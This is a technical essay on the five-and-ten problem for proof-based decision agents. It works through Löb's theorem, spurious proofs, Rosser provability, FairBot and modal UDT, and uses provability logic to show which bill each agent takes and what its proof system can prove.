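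(A(Q())=1 → U()=5) and (A(Q())≠1 → U()≤5).

Q goes through all possible proofs until it finds a proof of X, and then returns it. Q and X have to mention each other, which is possible by quining.

Suppose that X is provable. Then Q eventually finds a proof of X and passes it to the agent. The agent verifies that the proof is valid and has the right form, then returns 1, and the universe returns 5. The first half of X is therefore true, and the second half is true because the agent returned 1. This reasoning can be carried out in T, so T proves □X → X and, by Löb's theorem, proves X. Q therefore finds a proof of X, and the agent takes action 1 and gets 5 instead of 10.

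X is also a Henkin sentence if we read A(Q())≠1 as "the agent does not return 1". X is then true exactly when the agent returns 1, which it does exactly when X is provable.

Q gives the agent only valid proofs, and it affects the agent's decision only through its choice of which valid proof to look for. In the comments, Vladimir Nesov identified two features that make Q dangerous. Q skips the natural proofs and keeps searching until it finds a spurious one, and the agent acts on whatever Q returns. He called the first feature "motivated skepticism", which a search that accepted any proof would not have.

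The default agent has both features without outside help. It skips the proof that the ten pays more and keeps searching until it finds P. Fallenstein notes that Slepnev's construction is easy to adapt to agents with a built-in fallback. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) adds that it doesn't matter whether an adversary presents such a proof or the agent thinks of it alone.

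Q can do more damage than the default agent's own search. The default agent will not take the five if the five pays the lowest utility on its list. The agent in Slepnev's example has no such protection, because for any action a that really yields u, Q can look for a proof that a yields u and that every other action yields at most u. The same Löbian step makes that sentence provable. Slepnev concluded that valid mathematical arguments can make an agent choose arbitrary actions, so requiring an agent's reasoning module to return only valid proofs is not enough.

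### Agents that act on the first proof they find

One repair is to let the agent accept honest proofs as well. Demski and Garrabrant concede that they had "slightly cheated" by making the ten the default, and they describe an agent that looks for any proof of what both actions lead to, then takes the action with the higher utility. If it searches proofs in order of length, it takes the ten, because the honest proof needs only a few lines about the universe program, while a spurious proof has to cover the agent and its whole search.

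Demski and Garrabrant do not think this lasts once the universe becomes more complicated. Suppose the universe program runs a long calculation before it returns 10, and the answer is provably always 10. The payoffs have not changed, but a genuine proof of A=10 → U=10 must now account for the calculation. A spurious proof of A=10 → U=0 can skip it, because it only has to show that the agent does not take the ten. They conclude that the shortest proof will be spurious.

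Slepnev had given a similar warning in 2012. A designer might innocently build a reasoning module that starts with the actions likely to have short proofs. A long calculation on the better branch would then push the search towards the worse action. He added that if the long calculation ends in 0 instead of 10, the action with the short spurious proof is the right one, so the agent may choose well for a bad reason.

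In 2012, a commenter called orthonormal asked Slepnev about an agent that lists proofs by length and acts on the first suitable one: can we write a universe that guarantees that a particular spurious proof turns up first? Slepnev did not know. Another commenter, gRR, tried several constructions in which the universe program itself searches for the spurious proof and adjusts the payoffs based on the result. Slepnev objected that the Löbian step fails in an early version because the agent "could find a different proof earlier". When gRR tried to exclude earlier proofs by appealing to the soundness of the proof system, Slepnev answered that the agent can't assume soundness, since soundness implies consistency. A further attempt gave the universe a stronger proof system than the agent's. Slepnev questioned one of its steps with a counterexample, and the thread contains no answer.

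*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, a later forum post, turns the same difficulty into a general objection to the Löbian argument's step from □P to A=5 (line 1 of the table above). If the agent stops at the first proof that favours either bill, a proof of P leads it to take the five only if that proof comes before any that favours the ten. T would have to prove that no proof favouring the ten comes earlier. According to the post, the obvious way to do so is to show that a provable sentence never has a shorter disproof, which T cannot prove in general.

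The objection succeeds against agents that act on the first proof they find. For them, □P → A=5 does not follow from the code. A proof in T could check every text up to a given length and confirm that none is a rival proof, but it would be longer than the texts it checks, so the agent would find it too late to matter. The eight-line argument therefore does not establish that such an agent takes the five. The objection does not show that the agent takes the ten in a complicated universe, however, and Demski and Garrabrant's claim about the shortest proof remains a plausible estimate of proof lengths.

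The objection fails against the default agent. A proof that favours the ten cannot stop that agent's search, because no line of its program responds to such a proof. The agent might find one of the other two sentences with x greater than y before it finds P, but it would still take the five. Line 1 therefore holds whatever else T proves, and in whatever order.

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* anticipates part of this reply. It grants that the step is valid if the agent searches only for P. But it says that such an agent is hard-coded to look for one arbitrary sentence and will either take the five or run forever, so we learn little from it. The default agent is less contrived. It looks for any proof that the alternative beats the fallback, which is natural for an agent with a fallback, and it takes the ten when the five pays nothing. A commenter on the post asked which agent algorithm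 it was testing, and the verdict does depend on the answer.

In 1936 the logician J. Barkley Rosser introduced a modified provability formula. As *On the depth of Gödel's incompleteness theorem* (2020) defines it, the formula holds for X when some number codes a proof of X and no number up to that one codes a proof of "not X". In that case, an agent that searches for both proofs at the same time and stops at the first one it finds will find the proof of X. The formula does not meet all three derivability conditions, so the proof of Löb's theorem does not carry over to it.

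A simplified agent searches for proofs of A=5 and of its negation. It takes the five if it finds a proof of A=5 first, and the ten if it finds a proof of the negation first. T proves that A=5 holds exactly when A=5 has a proof with no earlier disproof, so A=5 is a Henkin sentence for Rosser's formula. If it were a Henkin sentence for the ordinary formula □, Löb's theorem would imply that the agent takes the five. With Rosser's formula, the outcome depends on details such as how "y codes a proof of x" is written. *On the Truth of Gödelian and Rosserian Sentences* (2020) reports Taishi Kurahashi's result that some standard ways of writing it yield Rosser-type Henkin sentences that T neither proves nor refutes, while others do not. If A=5 is such a sentence, the agent searches forever.

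T proves that each of Rosser's own sentences is equivalent to that sentence's not being provable in his sense. *Extensional Independence* (2025) recounts that Guaspari and Solovay proved in 1979 that whether T proves all these sentences equivalent to one another also depends on how one constructs the provability formula.

Programmers who build theorem provers seldom have reason to worry about search order. Demski observes that they usually think of the proofs as a fixed collection to search through, and do not ask whether the order affects which theorems are true. But when an agent acts on the first proof it finds, the order can affect what the agent does, and therefore which sentences about the agent are true. A designer could easily pick a prover whose search order happens to lead the agent to take the five.

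## Why does the matching argument for the ten fail?

The proof that the agent takes the five seems to work equally well with the bills exchanged. Let Q be the sentence that favours the ten in the way that P favours the five:

(A=5 → U=0) and (A=10 → U=10).

Rischel's puzzle is the following argument. If T proves Q, then the ten is provably worth more, so the agent takes it, which makes Q true. By Löb's theorem, T therefore proves Q, and the agent takes the ten.

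| Line | What T is supposed to prove | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | **□Q → A=10** | **the agent's code?** |
| 2 | A=10 → U=10 | the universe's code |
| 3 | A=10 → (A=5 → U=0) | if A is 10, then A is not 5 |
| 4 | A=10 → Q | lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | □Q → Q | lines 1 and 4 |
| 6 | Q | line 5, Löb's theorem |
| 7 | □Q | line 6, checking |
| 8 | A=10 | lines 1 and 7 |

The argument fails because the agent's code does not support line 1. Lines 2 to 4 are correct, and the later lines would follow if line 1 were correct too.

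### The step from a proof to the ten

The agent, which again has an oracle, responds only to proofs of the three sentences with x greater than y. Q has x = 0 and y = 10, so a proof of Q doesn't affect what the agent does.

The code guarantees only that the agent takes the ten if T proves none of the three sentences. To get from □Q to A=10, we also need to know that if T proves Q, it proves neither P nor the other two sentences. The step "so the agent takes it" in the informal argument depends on this assumption.

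The assumption is easy to miss because people make it constantly. Mathematicians who have proved that a number is prime do not then check whether the same axioms also prove it composite. They assume the axioms are consistent, and for PA hardly anyone doubts this. But Löb's theorem applies only if T proves □Q → Q, so T itself would have to prove that if Q is provable, P is not.

### The strong reading is equivalent to Con(T)

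Line 1 is one of two claims about the ten that are easy to confuse:

- **Strong reading:** if T proves both A=5 → U=0 and A=10 → U=10, then A=10.
- **Weak reading:** if T proves A=10 → U=10, then A=10.

"Strong" and "weak" describe the premises. The strong reading requires more to be proved before we can conclude that the agent takes the ten, so it is the safer claim.

T proves two sentences exactly when it proves their conjunction, so the strong reading is □Q → A=10. We can reduce this reading to a statement about T alone.

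| Line | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Q ↔ A=10 | the universe's code, and A is 5 or 10 |
| 2 | □Q ↔ □(A=10) | line 1, checking and combining |
| 3 | A=10 ↔ ¬□(A=5) | the agent's code in its reduced form |
| 4 | (□Q → A=10) ↔ (□(A=10) → ¬□(A=5)) | lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | (□Q → A=10) ↔ ¬(□(A=10) and □(A=5)) | line 4, propositional logic |
| 6 | (□(A=10) and □(A=5)) ↔ □⊥ | A cannot be both 5 and 10, and a contradiction implies everything |
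| 7 | (□Q → A=10) ↔ Con(T) | lines 5 and 6 |

Line 1 holds because both halves of Q are true if the agent takes the ten. If it takes the five, U is 5, so the first half is false. Line 3 restates the equivalence A=5 ↔ □(A=5), using the fact that the agent takes one bill or the other.

By line 7, T proves that the strong reading is equivalent to Con(T). By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent T cannot prove Con(T), so it cannot prove the strong reading either. The matching argument for the ten therefore fails at its first line.

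If T is consistent, the strong reading is nevertheless true. Since T proves A=5, a consistent T does not prove A=10 and therefore does not prove Q. The premise of the strong reading is false, which makes the conditional true. For the same reason, □Q → Q is true, although Q is false because the agent takes the five. But Löb's theorem requires a proof of □Q → Q in T, and T has no such proof. If the truth of □Q → Q were enough, the theorem would give us a proof of Q, which is false.

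### What would happen if T proved Con(T)

Suppose that T did prove its own consistency. Both arguments would then go through.

| Line | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Con(T) | the supposition |
| 2 | □Q → A=10 | line 1 and the equivalence above |
| 3 | □(A=10) → A=10 | line 2, with A=10 in place of Q |
| 4 | A=10 | line 3, Löb's theorem |
| 5 | A=5 | the earlier argument for the five |
| 6 | ⊥ | lines 4 and 5 |

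So if T proved Con(T), T would be inconsistent. This is Gödel's second theorem again, derived here by reasoning about a program that chooses between two bills.

Rischel first suspected that the two arguments together showed the whole system to be inconsistent. They would if T could justify both, but a consistent T can justify only the argument for the five.

If T were inconsistent, the oracle would answer yes to the first question and the program would return 5, so the agent would not take both bills. T would still prove A=10, but that sentence would be false.

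### The weak reading is false

In the comments under Demski and Garrabrant's post, Rischel's conclusion was about the single conditional A=10 → U=10. This is the weak reading, which fails for a different reason.

T proves A=10 → U=10 from the universe program alone. By checking, T also proves that this conditional has a proof. So the premise of the weak reading is a theorem of T, and a conditional whose premise is a theorem is equivalent to its conclusion:

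(□(A=10 → U=10) → A=10) ↔ A=10.

For the default agent, A=10 is false. The agent has an easy proof that the ten pays ten, and it takes the five anyway.

T proves A=5, so it refutes the weak reading. Rischel was therefore right that the weak reading is unprovable if T is consistent. But his remark that the missing assumption "may be true, but is not provable" misleadingly suggests a true claim that T cannot prove. Adding Con(T) to the argument would not help, because the weak reading is false and true assumptions cannot imply a false conclusion.

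His explanation does work if the five pays nothing. In that universe, all three sentences that lead to the five are contradictions, so the agent takes the five only if T is inconsistent:

A=10 ↔ Con(T).

When the five pays 0, T still proves A=10 → U=10 from the universe's code, and it proves A=5 → U=0 the same way. Both readings therefore reduce to A=10, which is equivalent to Con(T). If T is consistent, the agent takes the ten and both readings are true, but T cannot prove either. When the five pays 5, this holds only for the strong reading.

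### Conflicting conditionals refute the action

Rischel said that the obvious argument for the ten assumes that T does not prove both

A=10 → U=0 and A=10 → U=10.

He equated this assumption with the consistency of T. But T can prove both A=10 → U=10 and A=10 → U=0 without contradicting itself, and for the default agent it does. It proves the first from the universe's code. It also proves A=5, which implies that A is not 10, so the second holds because its first part is false.

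Together, the two conditionals imply that if the agent took the ten, U would be both 0 and 10. So the agent does not take the ten, and the conditionals do not make T inconsistent.

Ordinary proofs by contradiction work the same way. The usual proof that the square root of 2 is irrational shows that if it were a fraction in lowest terms, the denominator would be even, and also that if it were such a fraction, the denominator would be odd. These two conditionals show that there is no such fraction, not that arithmetic is inconsistent.

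Fallenstein likewise notes that it is not obviously inconsistent for an agent to prove a wrong outcome for the bill it leaves.

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) uses the same reasoning in a lemma about agents that look for a provable outcome of each action. In that setting, PA always proves the conditional that links an action to its true outcome. If PA also proves a conditional that links the action to a different outcome, then it proves that the agent doesn't take the action, and so it proves every conditional about taking that action, whatever the outcome.

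T cannot prove both conditionals if adding A=10 to T as an axiom gives a consistent system, T + (A=10). In that system, the conditionals would yield U=0 and U=10, a contradiction. Requiring T + (A=10) to be consistent is stronger than requiring T to be consistent, because a consistent T could still refute A=10, which would make T + (A=10) inconsistent.

For the default agent, the requirement is also false. As *Predicativity through transfinite reflection* (2014) notes, T with an added axiom X is consistent exactly when T does not prove ¬X. Here X is A=10, and ¬X amounts to A=5. So

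Con(T + (A=10)) ↔ ¬□(A=5) ↔ A=10.

Rischel's assumption that T does not prove both conditionals is therefore equivalent to his conclusion that the agent takes the ten. The conclusion does follow from the assumption, but the argument is circular.

The equivalence also gives another proof that the agent takes the five. T + (A=10) has A=10 as an axiom, so by the equivalence it proves Con(T + (A=10)), which is its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, T + (A=10) is therefore inconsistent. Hence T refutes A=10, so T proves A=5 and the agent takes the five.

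### Why consistency is enough for the strong reading

The strong reading needs only the plain consistency of T because its premise also contains a conditional about the five. The universe's code gives the true outcome of taking each bill, so if T proves a different outcome for one of them, T also proves that the agent doesn't take that bill.

| T proves | Actions that T refutes |
|---|---|
| only the true outcomes: A=5 → U=5 and A=10 → U=10 | neither |
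| also A=10 → U=0 | the ten |
| also A=5 → U=0 | the five |
| also both of these | both, so T is inconsistent |

The weak reading starts in the first row. A rival proof that favours the five adds A=10 → U=0, which moves us to the second row. T then rules out the ten but not the five, so T can be consistent.

The strong reading starts in the third row, where T proves that the agent doesn't take the five. If there were also a rival proof, T would prove that the agent doesn't take the ten either. But T proves that the agent takes one of the two bills, so T would be inconsistent. Therefore, if T is consistent and proves Q, there is no rival proof, and the agent would take the ten.

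The false conditional about the five, A=5 → U=0, therefore matters most, because it can hold only if the agent does not take the five. T cannot infer anything about what the agent does from A=10 → U=10.

### Finding a proof and not finding one

Rischel ended with a better explanation of the asymmetry, which is that the agent takes the five if it finds a proof that the five is better and takes the ten if it doesn't. He thought that not finding that proof seemed easier than finding a proof that the ten is better, but was "not provably easier".

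The two conditions differ as □X and ¬□X do. If a sentence has a proof in T, T can prove that it has one, but a consistent T can never prove that a sentence has no proof in T.

For this agent, however, the second condition is harder to meet as well as harder to prove. A direct proof that the ten pays more takes only a few lines of reasoning about the universe. But the agent can never meet the condition of not finding a proof that the five is better, because Löb's theorem supplies one.

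The distinction also explains why the argument for the ten assumes Con(T) rather than the stronger claim that T is sound. A=10 is equivalent to the claim that no number codes a proof of A=5. Let X be any claim that no number passes a certain mechanical test. If X is false, some number passes the test, and T can prove that it does, which refutes X. If T also proves X, then T is inconsistent. So Con(T) implies □X → X for every such X.

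*Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) states that Con(T) is equivalent to the collection of all conditionals □X → X in which X is a statement that every number passes a suitable mechanical test. Even a very weak system of arithmetic can prove this equivalence.

Consistency does not guarantee that a provable sentence is true if the sentence claims that some number passes a test. For example, adding the false axiom "T proves a contradiction" to a consistent T gives a system that is still consistent but proves that false sentence. A=5 is also a sentence of this kind, since it is equivalent to the claim that some number codes a proof of A=5.

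The agent's code makes it take the five whenever T proves A=5, so □(A=5) → A=5 holds even if T is unsound. No line of the code makes the agent take the ten whenever T proves A=10, so □(A=10) → A=10 needs more trust in T.

### The same asymmetry between cooperation and defection

The difference between finding a proof and not finding one can also favour the better outcome. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that read each other's code before choosing to cooperate or defect. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

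One of their programs, FairBot, cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. Let C be the sentence "FairBot cooperates when it plays against FairBot". By the program's code,

C ↔ □C.

The same equivalence holds for A=5, so Löb's theorem gives a proof of C, and the two copies cooperate. Barasz and colleagues remark that FairBot's "positive criterion for action" breaks the symmetry between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, which at first seems just as coherent. FairBot cooperates if a proof exists and defects otherwise.

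We can test this with the matching argument for defection, which needs PA to prove □¬C → ¬C. FairBot defects exactly when PA does not prove C, so this formula is equivalent to the statement that PA does not prove both C and ¬C. That statement is Con(PA), which PA cannot prove if it is consistent.

Mutual cooperation here corresponds to the five, and mutual defection to the ten. Löb's theorem applies whether an outcome is good or bad. When the proof search succeeds, FairBot is designed to produce the good outcome, whereas the default agent takes the worse bill.

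PA can be unable to prove that an agent takes its fallback even when the opponent is very simple. DefectBot always defects, and PA easily proves that it does. But PA, if consistent, cannot prove that it has no proof of DefectBot's cooperation, so it cannot prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, although FairBot does. PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent can prove both statements, and Barasz and colleagues call this distinction between the two systems "essential".

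*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) explains that if PA is inconsistent, it proves everything, so programs such as FairBot always find the proof they need and always cooperate. Proving that one of them ever defects therefore requires assuming that PA is consistent.

The same reasoning applies to the default agent. If T is inconsistent, the agent takes the five, and T can prove this from the code:

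□⊥ → A=5.

The contrapositive is A=10 → Con(T), so if T proved A=10, it would also prove its own consistency. A consistent T can therefore never prove that the default agent takes the ten, even in a universe where the agent does take it. This argument holds whatever the two bills are worth, because it depends only on what the program does when the oracle answers yes to everything.

### Could an agent meet both conditions?

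Gurkenglas answered Rischel by considering two conditions together. In terms of A, they are:

- □(A=5) → A=5
- □(A=10) → A=10

By Löb's theorem, an agent constructed to meet both would have to return both numbers.

We can make the argument precise without Löb's theorem. Suppose T is inconsistent. Then it proves both A=5 and A=10, so the two conditions require the agent to return both 5 and 10. Since a program returns at most one number, at least one condition fails. The two conditions together therefore imply Con(T), and T can prove this implication.

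If T could prove both conditions from the agent's code, it would also prove Con(T). So if T is consistent, it cannot prove both conditions from any agent's code, however the programmer arranges the searches and whether or not the program runs forever when it finds conflicting proofs.

The word "constructed" matters in Gurkenglas's argument. If T is consistent, the default agent meets both conditions. It meets the first because of its code, so T can derive that condition from the program. It meets the second only because T never proves A=10, which is a fact about T that is not in the program.

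Nor does it help to give the agent a separate test for the ten after the test for the five. The program would then contain the instruction "if some proof favours the ten, return 10", but it would reach this instruction only when no proof favours the five. In this universe, the honest proof satisfies the new test at once. We again get

A=10 ↔ ¬□(A=5),

and the strong reading is again equivalent to Con(T).

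### An agent without a fallback

Benson-Tilsen considers the matching argument for an agent that has no default. The agent looks for a provable outcome for each action, then takes the action whose outcome is higher. An informal derivation shows that it takes the five, but if every step were valid, the same derivation would also show that it takes the ten, and PA would be inconsistent. Benson-Tilsen attributes the error to the steps from "a proof exists" to "the agent finds that proof", which require knowing the order in which the agent searches.

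The paper then gives the agent an oracle and a known search order. For each action, the agent goes through a list of possible utilities and records the first one it can prove the action yields. It takes the action with the highest recorded utility and uses a fixed rule to break ties. Suppose the list is 0, 5, 10 for both bills and the tie-breaking rule favours the five.

The argument for the five starts by supposing that T proves the agent does not take the ten. Then T also proves A=10 → U=0, so the agent records 0 for the ten. For the five it records 5, or 0 if T refutes the five as well. The agent breaks ties in favor of the five, so it takes the five in both cases. So T proves that if T refutes A=10, then A=10 is false. By Löb's theorem, T refutes A=10, and the agent takes the five.

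When the bills are exchanged, the assumption is that T proves that the agent does not take the five. The agent then records 0 for the five. If T does not also prove that the agent does not take the ten, the agent records 10 for the ten and takes it. If T does prove this, the agent records 0 for both, and it takes the five because of the tie. To exclude this second case, T would have to prove that T does not refute both actions, which is Con(T).

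If we change the tie-breaking rule to favour the ten and keep the payoffs and search order the same, the argument for the ten works without Con(T), the argument for the five requires Con(T), and the agent takes the ten. The tie-breaking rule therefore decides which bill the agent takes, even though a tie at 0 can arise only if T is inconsistent.

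## What happens if the agent acts on the best outcome it can prove?

The agent in Benson-Tilsen's paper tries the utilities for each action from the lowest up, so a spurious proof that the ten pays nothing can put it off the ten. The maximizing agent tries them from the highest down and takes the first action that it can prove to yield one of them:

```
A():
    for each utility u on a list, from highest to lowest:
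        for each action a, in a fixed order:
            if T proves A() = a → U() = u: return a
    return a fixed default action
```

The agent again has an oracle for what T proves, so its search has no time limit. In the five-and-ten universe, T proves A=10 → U=10, so the program never reaches its last line.

Vladimir Slepnev, Benja Fallenstein and others developed this agent around 2014 and called it modal updateless decision theory, or modal UDT. "Modal" refers to □, which logicians treat as an operator of modal logic. Slepnev proposed the formulation in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (cousin_it, 2017), a post with comments older than its listed date. In one of those comments, Fallenstein welcomed the change because it put these agents in the same framework as FairBot and related agents.

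### The five comes first

Suppose the list is 10, 5, 0, and at each utility the agent checks the five before the ten. Only two checks matter:

| Check | T must prove | This is equivalent to | If T proves it, the agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A=5 → U=10 | A=10 | the five |
| 2 | A=10 → U=10 | a theorem of T | the ten |

The five pays 5, so A=5 → U=10 can hold only if the agent does not take the five. The first check therefore succeeds exactly when T proves A=10. If it fails, the second succeeds. T can read all this off the two programs, so it proves

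A=10 ↔ ¬□(A=10).

For this agent, A=10 is a Gödel sentence, whereas A=5 was a Henkin sentence for the default agent. T proves that A=10 is equivalent to Con(T). If T is consistent, the agent takes the ten, but T does not prove that it does.

The weak reading, "if T proves A=10 → U=10, then A=10", still reduces to A=10, which was false for the default agent but is equivalent to Con(T) for this one. The strong reading reduces to □(A=10) → A=10. Since A=10 is equivalent to ¬□(A=10), this implication is also equivalent to ¬□(A=10), and therefore to Con(T). Rischel's remark that the missing assumption may be true but is not provable is therefore correct for this agent, although it was misleading about the default agent.

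But the assumption has to exclude a proof that the five pays 10, which is not quite what he had in mind. He wanted to exclude a second proof, that the ten pays nothing. That proof would do no harm here, because the agent takes the ten while it is still checking the utility 10 and never gets down to 0.

### The ten comes first

If the agent uses the same list but checks the ten before the five, it first checks whether T proves A=10 → U=10. T does prove this, so the agent takes the ten. This reasoning can be formalized in T, so T proves A=10 without any assumption about consistency, and both readings are theorems.

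In this case T also proves A=5 → U=u for every u, including 10, because it proves A≠5. These spurious proofs make the five look as good as the ten or better, but they don't affect the agent's choice because it has already stopped at the highest utility on its list.

### A utility that no action yields

Suppose 100 is added at the top of the list of utilities, and the ten still comes first among the actions. Neither bill pays 100, but a designer who does not know the universe in advance might well include utilities that turn out to be unreachable.

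| Check | T must prove | This is equivalent to | If T proves it, the agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A=10 → U=100 | A=5 | the ten |
| 2 | A=5 → U=100 | A=10 | the five |
| 3 | A=10 → U=10 | a theorem of T | the ten |

The agent takes the ten if the first check succeeds, or if the second fails. (If both would succeed, the first settles the matter.) Hence

A=10 ↔ (□(A=5) or ¬□(A=10)).

A still higher utility, say 1,000, would add nothing, since it would only repeat the first two checks. This sentence is neither a Henkin sentence nor a Gödel sentence, and it is hard to see from the formula what the agent does, but there is a mechanical way to find out.

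### A chain of worlds

Modal logicians evaluate sentences with □ at points that they call worlds. For our purpose the worlds are just numbered positions, 1, 2, 3 and so on, and one rule covers □:

□X holds at a world if X holds at every lower world.

"Not", "and" and "or" work as usual at each world, and ⊥ holds nowhere. No world is below world 1, so □X holds there for every X, even when X is ⊥. We evaluate the agent's sentence starting at world 1 and working upwards. Its value at each world depends only on values already found at lower worlds, so the apparent circularity in "A=10 holds if T does not prove A=10" causes no trouble.

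| World | □(A=5) | □(A=10) | A=10 | □⊥ | □□⊥ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | true | true | true |
| 2 | false | true | **false** | false | true |
| 3 | false | false | true | false | false |
| 4 and above | false | false | true | false | false |

At world 1 both boxes hold, and □(A=5) makes A=10 true. The only world below world 2 is world 1, where the agent takes the ten, so at world 2 □(A=10) holds and □(A=5) does not, which makes A=10 false. From world 3 upwards, the lower worlds include one where the agent takes the ten and one where it does not. Neither box holds, and the agent takes the ten because the second check fails.

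A=10 therefore fails only at world 2. To turn this back into a statement about T, we look for a sentence that holds at world 2 and nowhere else. The last two columns supply one, since □□⊥ holds there and □⊥ does not:

A=5 ↔ (¬□⊥ and □□⊥).

The agent takes the five exactly when T is consistent but proves its own inconsistency. For example, T could be PA plus the false axiom "PA proves a contradiction"; this theory is consistent if PA is. T can prove that if T is inconsistent, the first check succeeds and the agent takes the ten. Since T proves that it is inconsistent, it proves A=10, and therefore A=5 → U=100. The first check fails because T is consistent and so cannot prove A=5 as well. The second check succeeds, so the agent takes the five because T proves that doing so pays 100, but it gets only 5.

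If T is sound, it never proves its own inconsistency, so the agent takes the ten. But T cannot prove that the agent takes the ten. By the table, A=10 is equivalent to □□⊥ → □⊥, which is □P → P with □⊥ for P. If T proved this, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove □⊥, its own inconsistency, which a sound T never does.

The same method confirms the earlier results. When A=10 ↔ ¬□(A=10), the sentence A=10 is false at world 1 and true from world 2 upwards, as Con(T) is. When A=5 ↔ □(A=5), as for the default agent, the sentence A=5 is true at every world, as a theorem should be.

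### Why the chain gives the right answers

Two theorems let us use a diagram of imaginary worlds to work out what PA proves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Krister Segerberg showed in 1971, without knowing that the logic GL had anything to do with arithmetic, that GL proves exactly the formulas that hold at every world of every finite tree of a certain kind. In these trees, each world has access to all the worlds further along its branches but not to itself, and □X holds at a world if X holds at every world it has access to. By Solovay's theorem, GL proves a formula if and only if PA proves every sentence obtained by replacing the formula's letters with arithmetical sentences. To prove the harder direction, Solovay took a tree where the formula fails and simulated it inside arithmetic, which yields a particular sentence that PA does not prove.

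A chain can replace the trees because our sentences have no letters, only □, ⊥ and the connectives. The height of a world is the number of worlds on the longest path that starts there. A world of height 4 has access to worlds of heights 3, 2 and 1, and to none of height 4 or more. So a sentence without letters has the same value at all worlds of the same height, and a single chain contains every height.

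The agent's sentence is a claim about a program, so it is not built from □ and ⊥. But A appears only inside a □ in its defining equivalence, and any two sentences that satisfy such an equivalence are provably equivalent. Barasz and colleagues use this uniqueness to show that two modal agents playing each other have well-defined actions that depend only on their modal formulas, not on other details of their code. Two of them also wrote a program that checked the paper's results.

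We translated the agent's action using one half of Solovay's theorem, that T proves whatever GL proves. This half holds for every T considered here, sound or not, so the formula for A=5 is correct even for a system that proves its own inconsistency. The other half, that T does not prove a formula that fails at some world, does not hold for every T. The encyclopedia's condition for this half is that T proves no false claim that some number passes a simple test. PA with the axiom "PA proves a contradiction" violates this condition, and that system proves A=10 in the case with the unreachable 100, although A=10 fails at world 2.

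We can also read off the chain whether a sentence is true, as well as whether T proves it. Boolos (2010), in *On GL*, describes the normal form theorem for sentences without letters as one of the oldest results in provability logic. According to *On the nonexistence of certain normal forms in the logic of provability* (2014), each such sentence is equivalent in GL to a combination, by "and", "or" and "not", of statements in the series ¬□⊥, ¬□□⊥, ¬□□□⊥, .... The statement with k boxes is false at worlds 1 to k and true at all higher ones, so the value of any combination eventually stays constant as we go up the chain. If T is sound, every statement in the series is true, which matches its value high up the chain. A sentence without letters is then true if it holds at all sufficiently high worlds, and provable if it holds at every world.

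### The agent takes the ten without being able to prove it

The worlds correspond to ways in which T might be defective. An inconsistent T matches world 1, a consistent T that proves its own inconsistency matches world 2, and every sound T belongs with the higher ones. For each kind of T, this is what the agent takes:

| Utilities, and the action checked first | T inconsistent | T consistent but proves its own inconsistency | T does not prove its own inconsistency | Does a sound T prove A=10? |
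|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0; the five first | 5 | 10 | 10 | no |
| 10, 5, 0; the ten first | 10 | 10 | 10 | yes |
| 100, 10, 5, 0; the ten first | 10 | 5 | 10 | no |

Someone who trusts T can predict that the agent takes the ten in all three cases, but the amount of trust required varies. In the first row, assuming that T is consistent is enough. In the third row it is not enough, because the middle column shows a consistent system that leads the agent to take the five. That row requires ¬□□⊥, which says that T remains consistent after we add Con(T) as an axiom.

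Barasz and colleagues write PA+1 for PA with the axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 for PA+1 with the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. If the agent searches in PA, PA+1 proves that it takes the ten in the first row, while the third row requires PA+2.

T's inability to predict the agent protects this program, though not the default agent, from finding a proof that the five pays more. Suppose a sound T did prove A=10 in the third row. It would then also prove A=5 → U=100. The agent would find that proof and take the five, so T would have proved something false. A sound T therefore cannot prove A=10.

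Reading the list from the top makes the difference. If T refutes an action, it proves every utility for that action, including the highest, and the maximizing agent takes an action when it finds a proof that the action yields the highest utility. (The chicken rule is a separate instruction to take any action that T refutes.) If the top utility on the list is unreachable, this argument rules out spurious proofs about every action. If T refuted any action, some check at the top utility would succeed, and the agent would take an action that T proves to yield that utility. T would then have proved a falsehood, which is impossible if T is sound.

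The second row is not a real exception. T refutes the five there and proves spurious things about it, but the agent already gets the best outcome on its list.

### When the agent does as well as any agent could

The three cases are instances of a general argument, which assumes that T is sound and that 10 is on the list. The list and the order of actions can otherwise be arbitrary. T proves A=10 → U=10, so the search stops at a utility of at least 10. It stops when it finds some conditional A=a → U=u that T proves, and the agent then takes a. The conditional is true because T is sound, and its first part is true because the agent takes a, so the agent gets u. Since u is at least 10 and only the ten pays that much, the agent has taken the ten.

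We have to assume that T is sound, but the agent doesn't use that assumption. The argument applies only to the conditional the agent acts on, whose "if" part the agent makes true. It doesn't show that every conditional T proves is a reasonable guide to what the other action would have paid.

In five-and-ten, T can prove what each action pays. The first optimality result for modal UDT dealt with universes where this is difficult. It applies to "provably extensional" decision problems, meaning that PA can prove that any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. For each such problem, there is a true axiom that, when added to PA, lets the maximizing agent get the best outcome any agent could get by searching for proofs in the enlarged system. The simplest such axiom states the actual outcome of each action, and with it the proof is essentially the one just given.

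Such an axiom supplies most of the answer. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves a version with weaker assumptions, following a suggestion from a commenter named Paul. On any provably extensional problem, the maximizing agent does at least as well as any other decision theory that can be written as a modal formula, provided that the agent's proof system is sound and proves which action the rival takes and what outcome it gets. By extensionality, the system then also proves that the maximizing agent would get the same outcome from the same action. The agent's search stops there unless it has already found an outcome at least as good.

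A comment under that post attributes to Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff the observation that a strong enough consistency axiom can replace a special axiom for each problem. The rival's action and its outcome are sentences without letters, so in the chain each has a constant value from some world n+1 upwards. An axiom ¬□…□⊥ with n boxes fails at worlds 1 to n and holds above them, so adding it removes the worlds where the values still vary and settles every question about the rival. For a given problem, the only extra knowledge the agent needs is that PA+1, PA+2 and so on are consistent up to some level.

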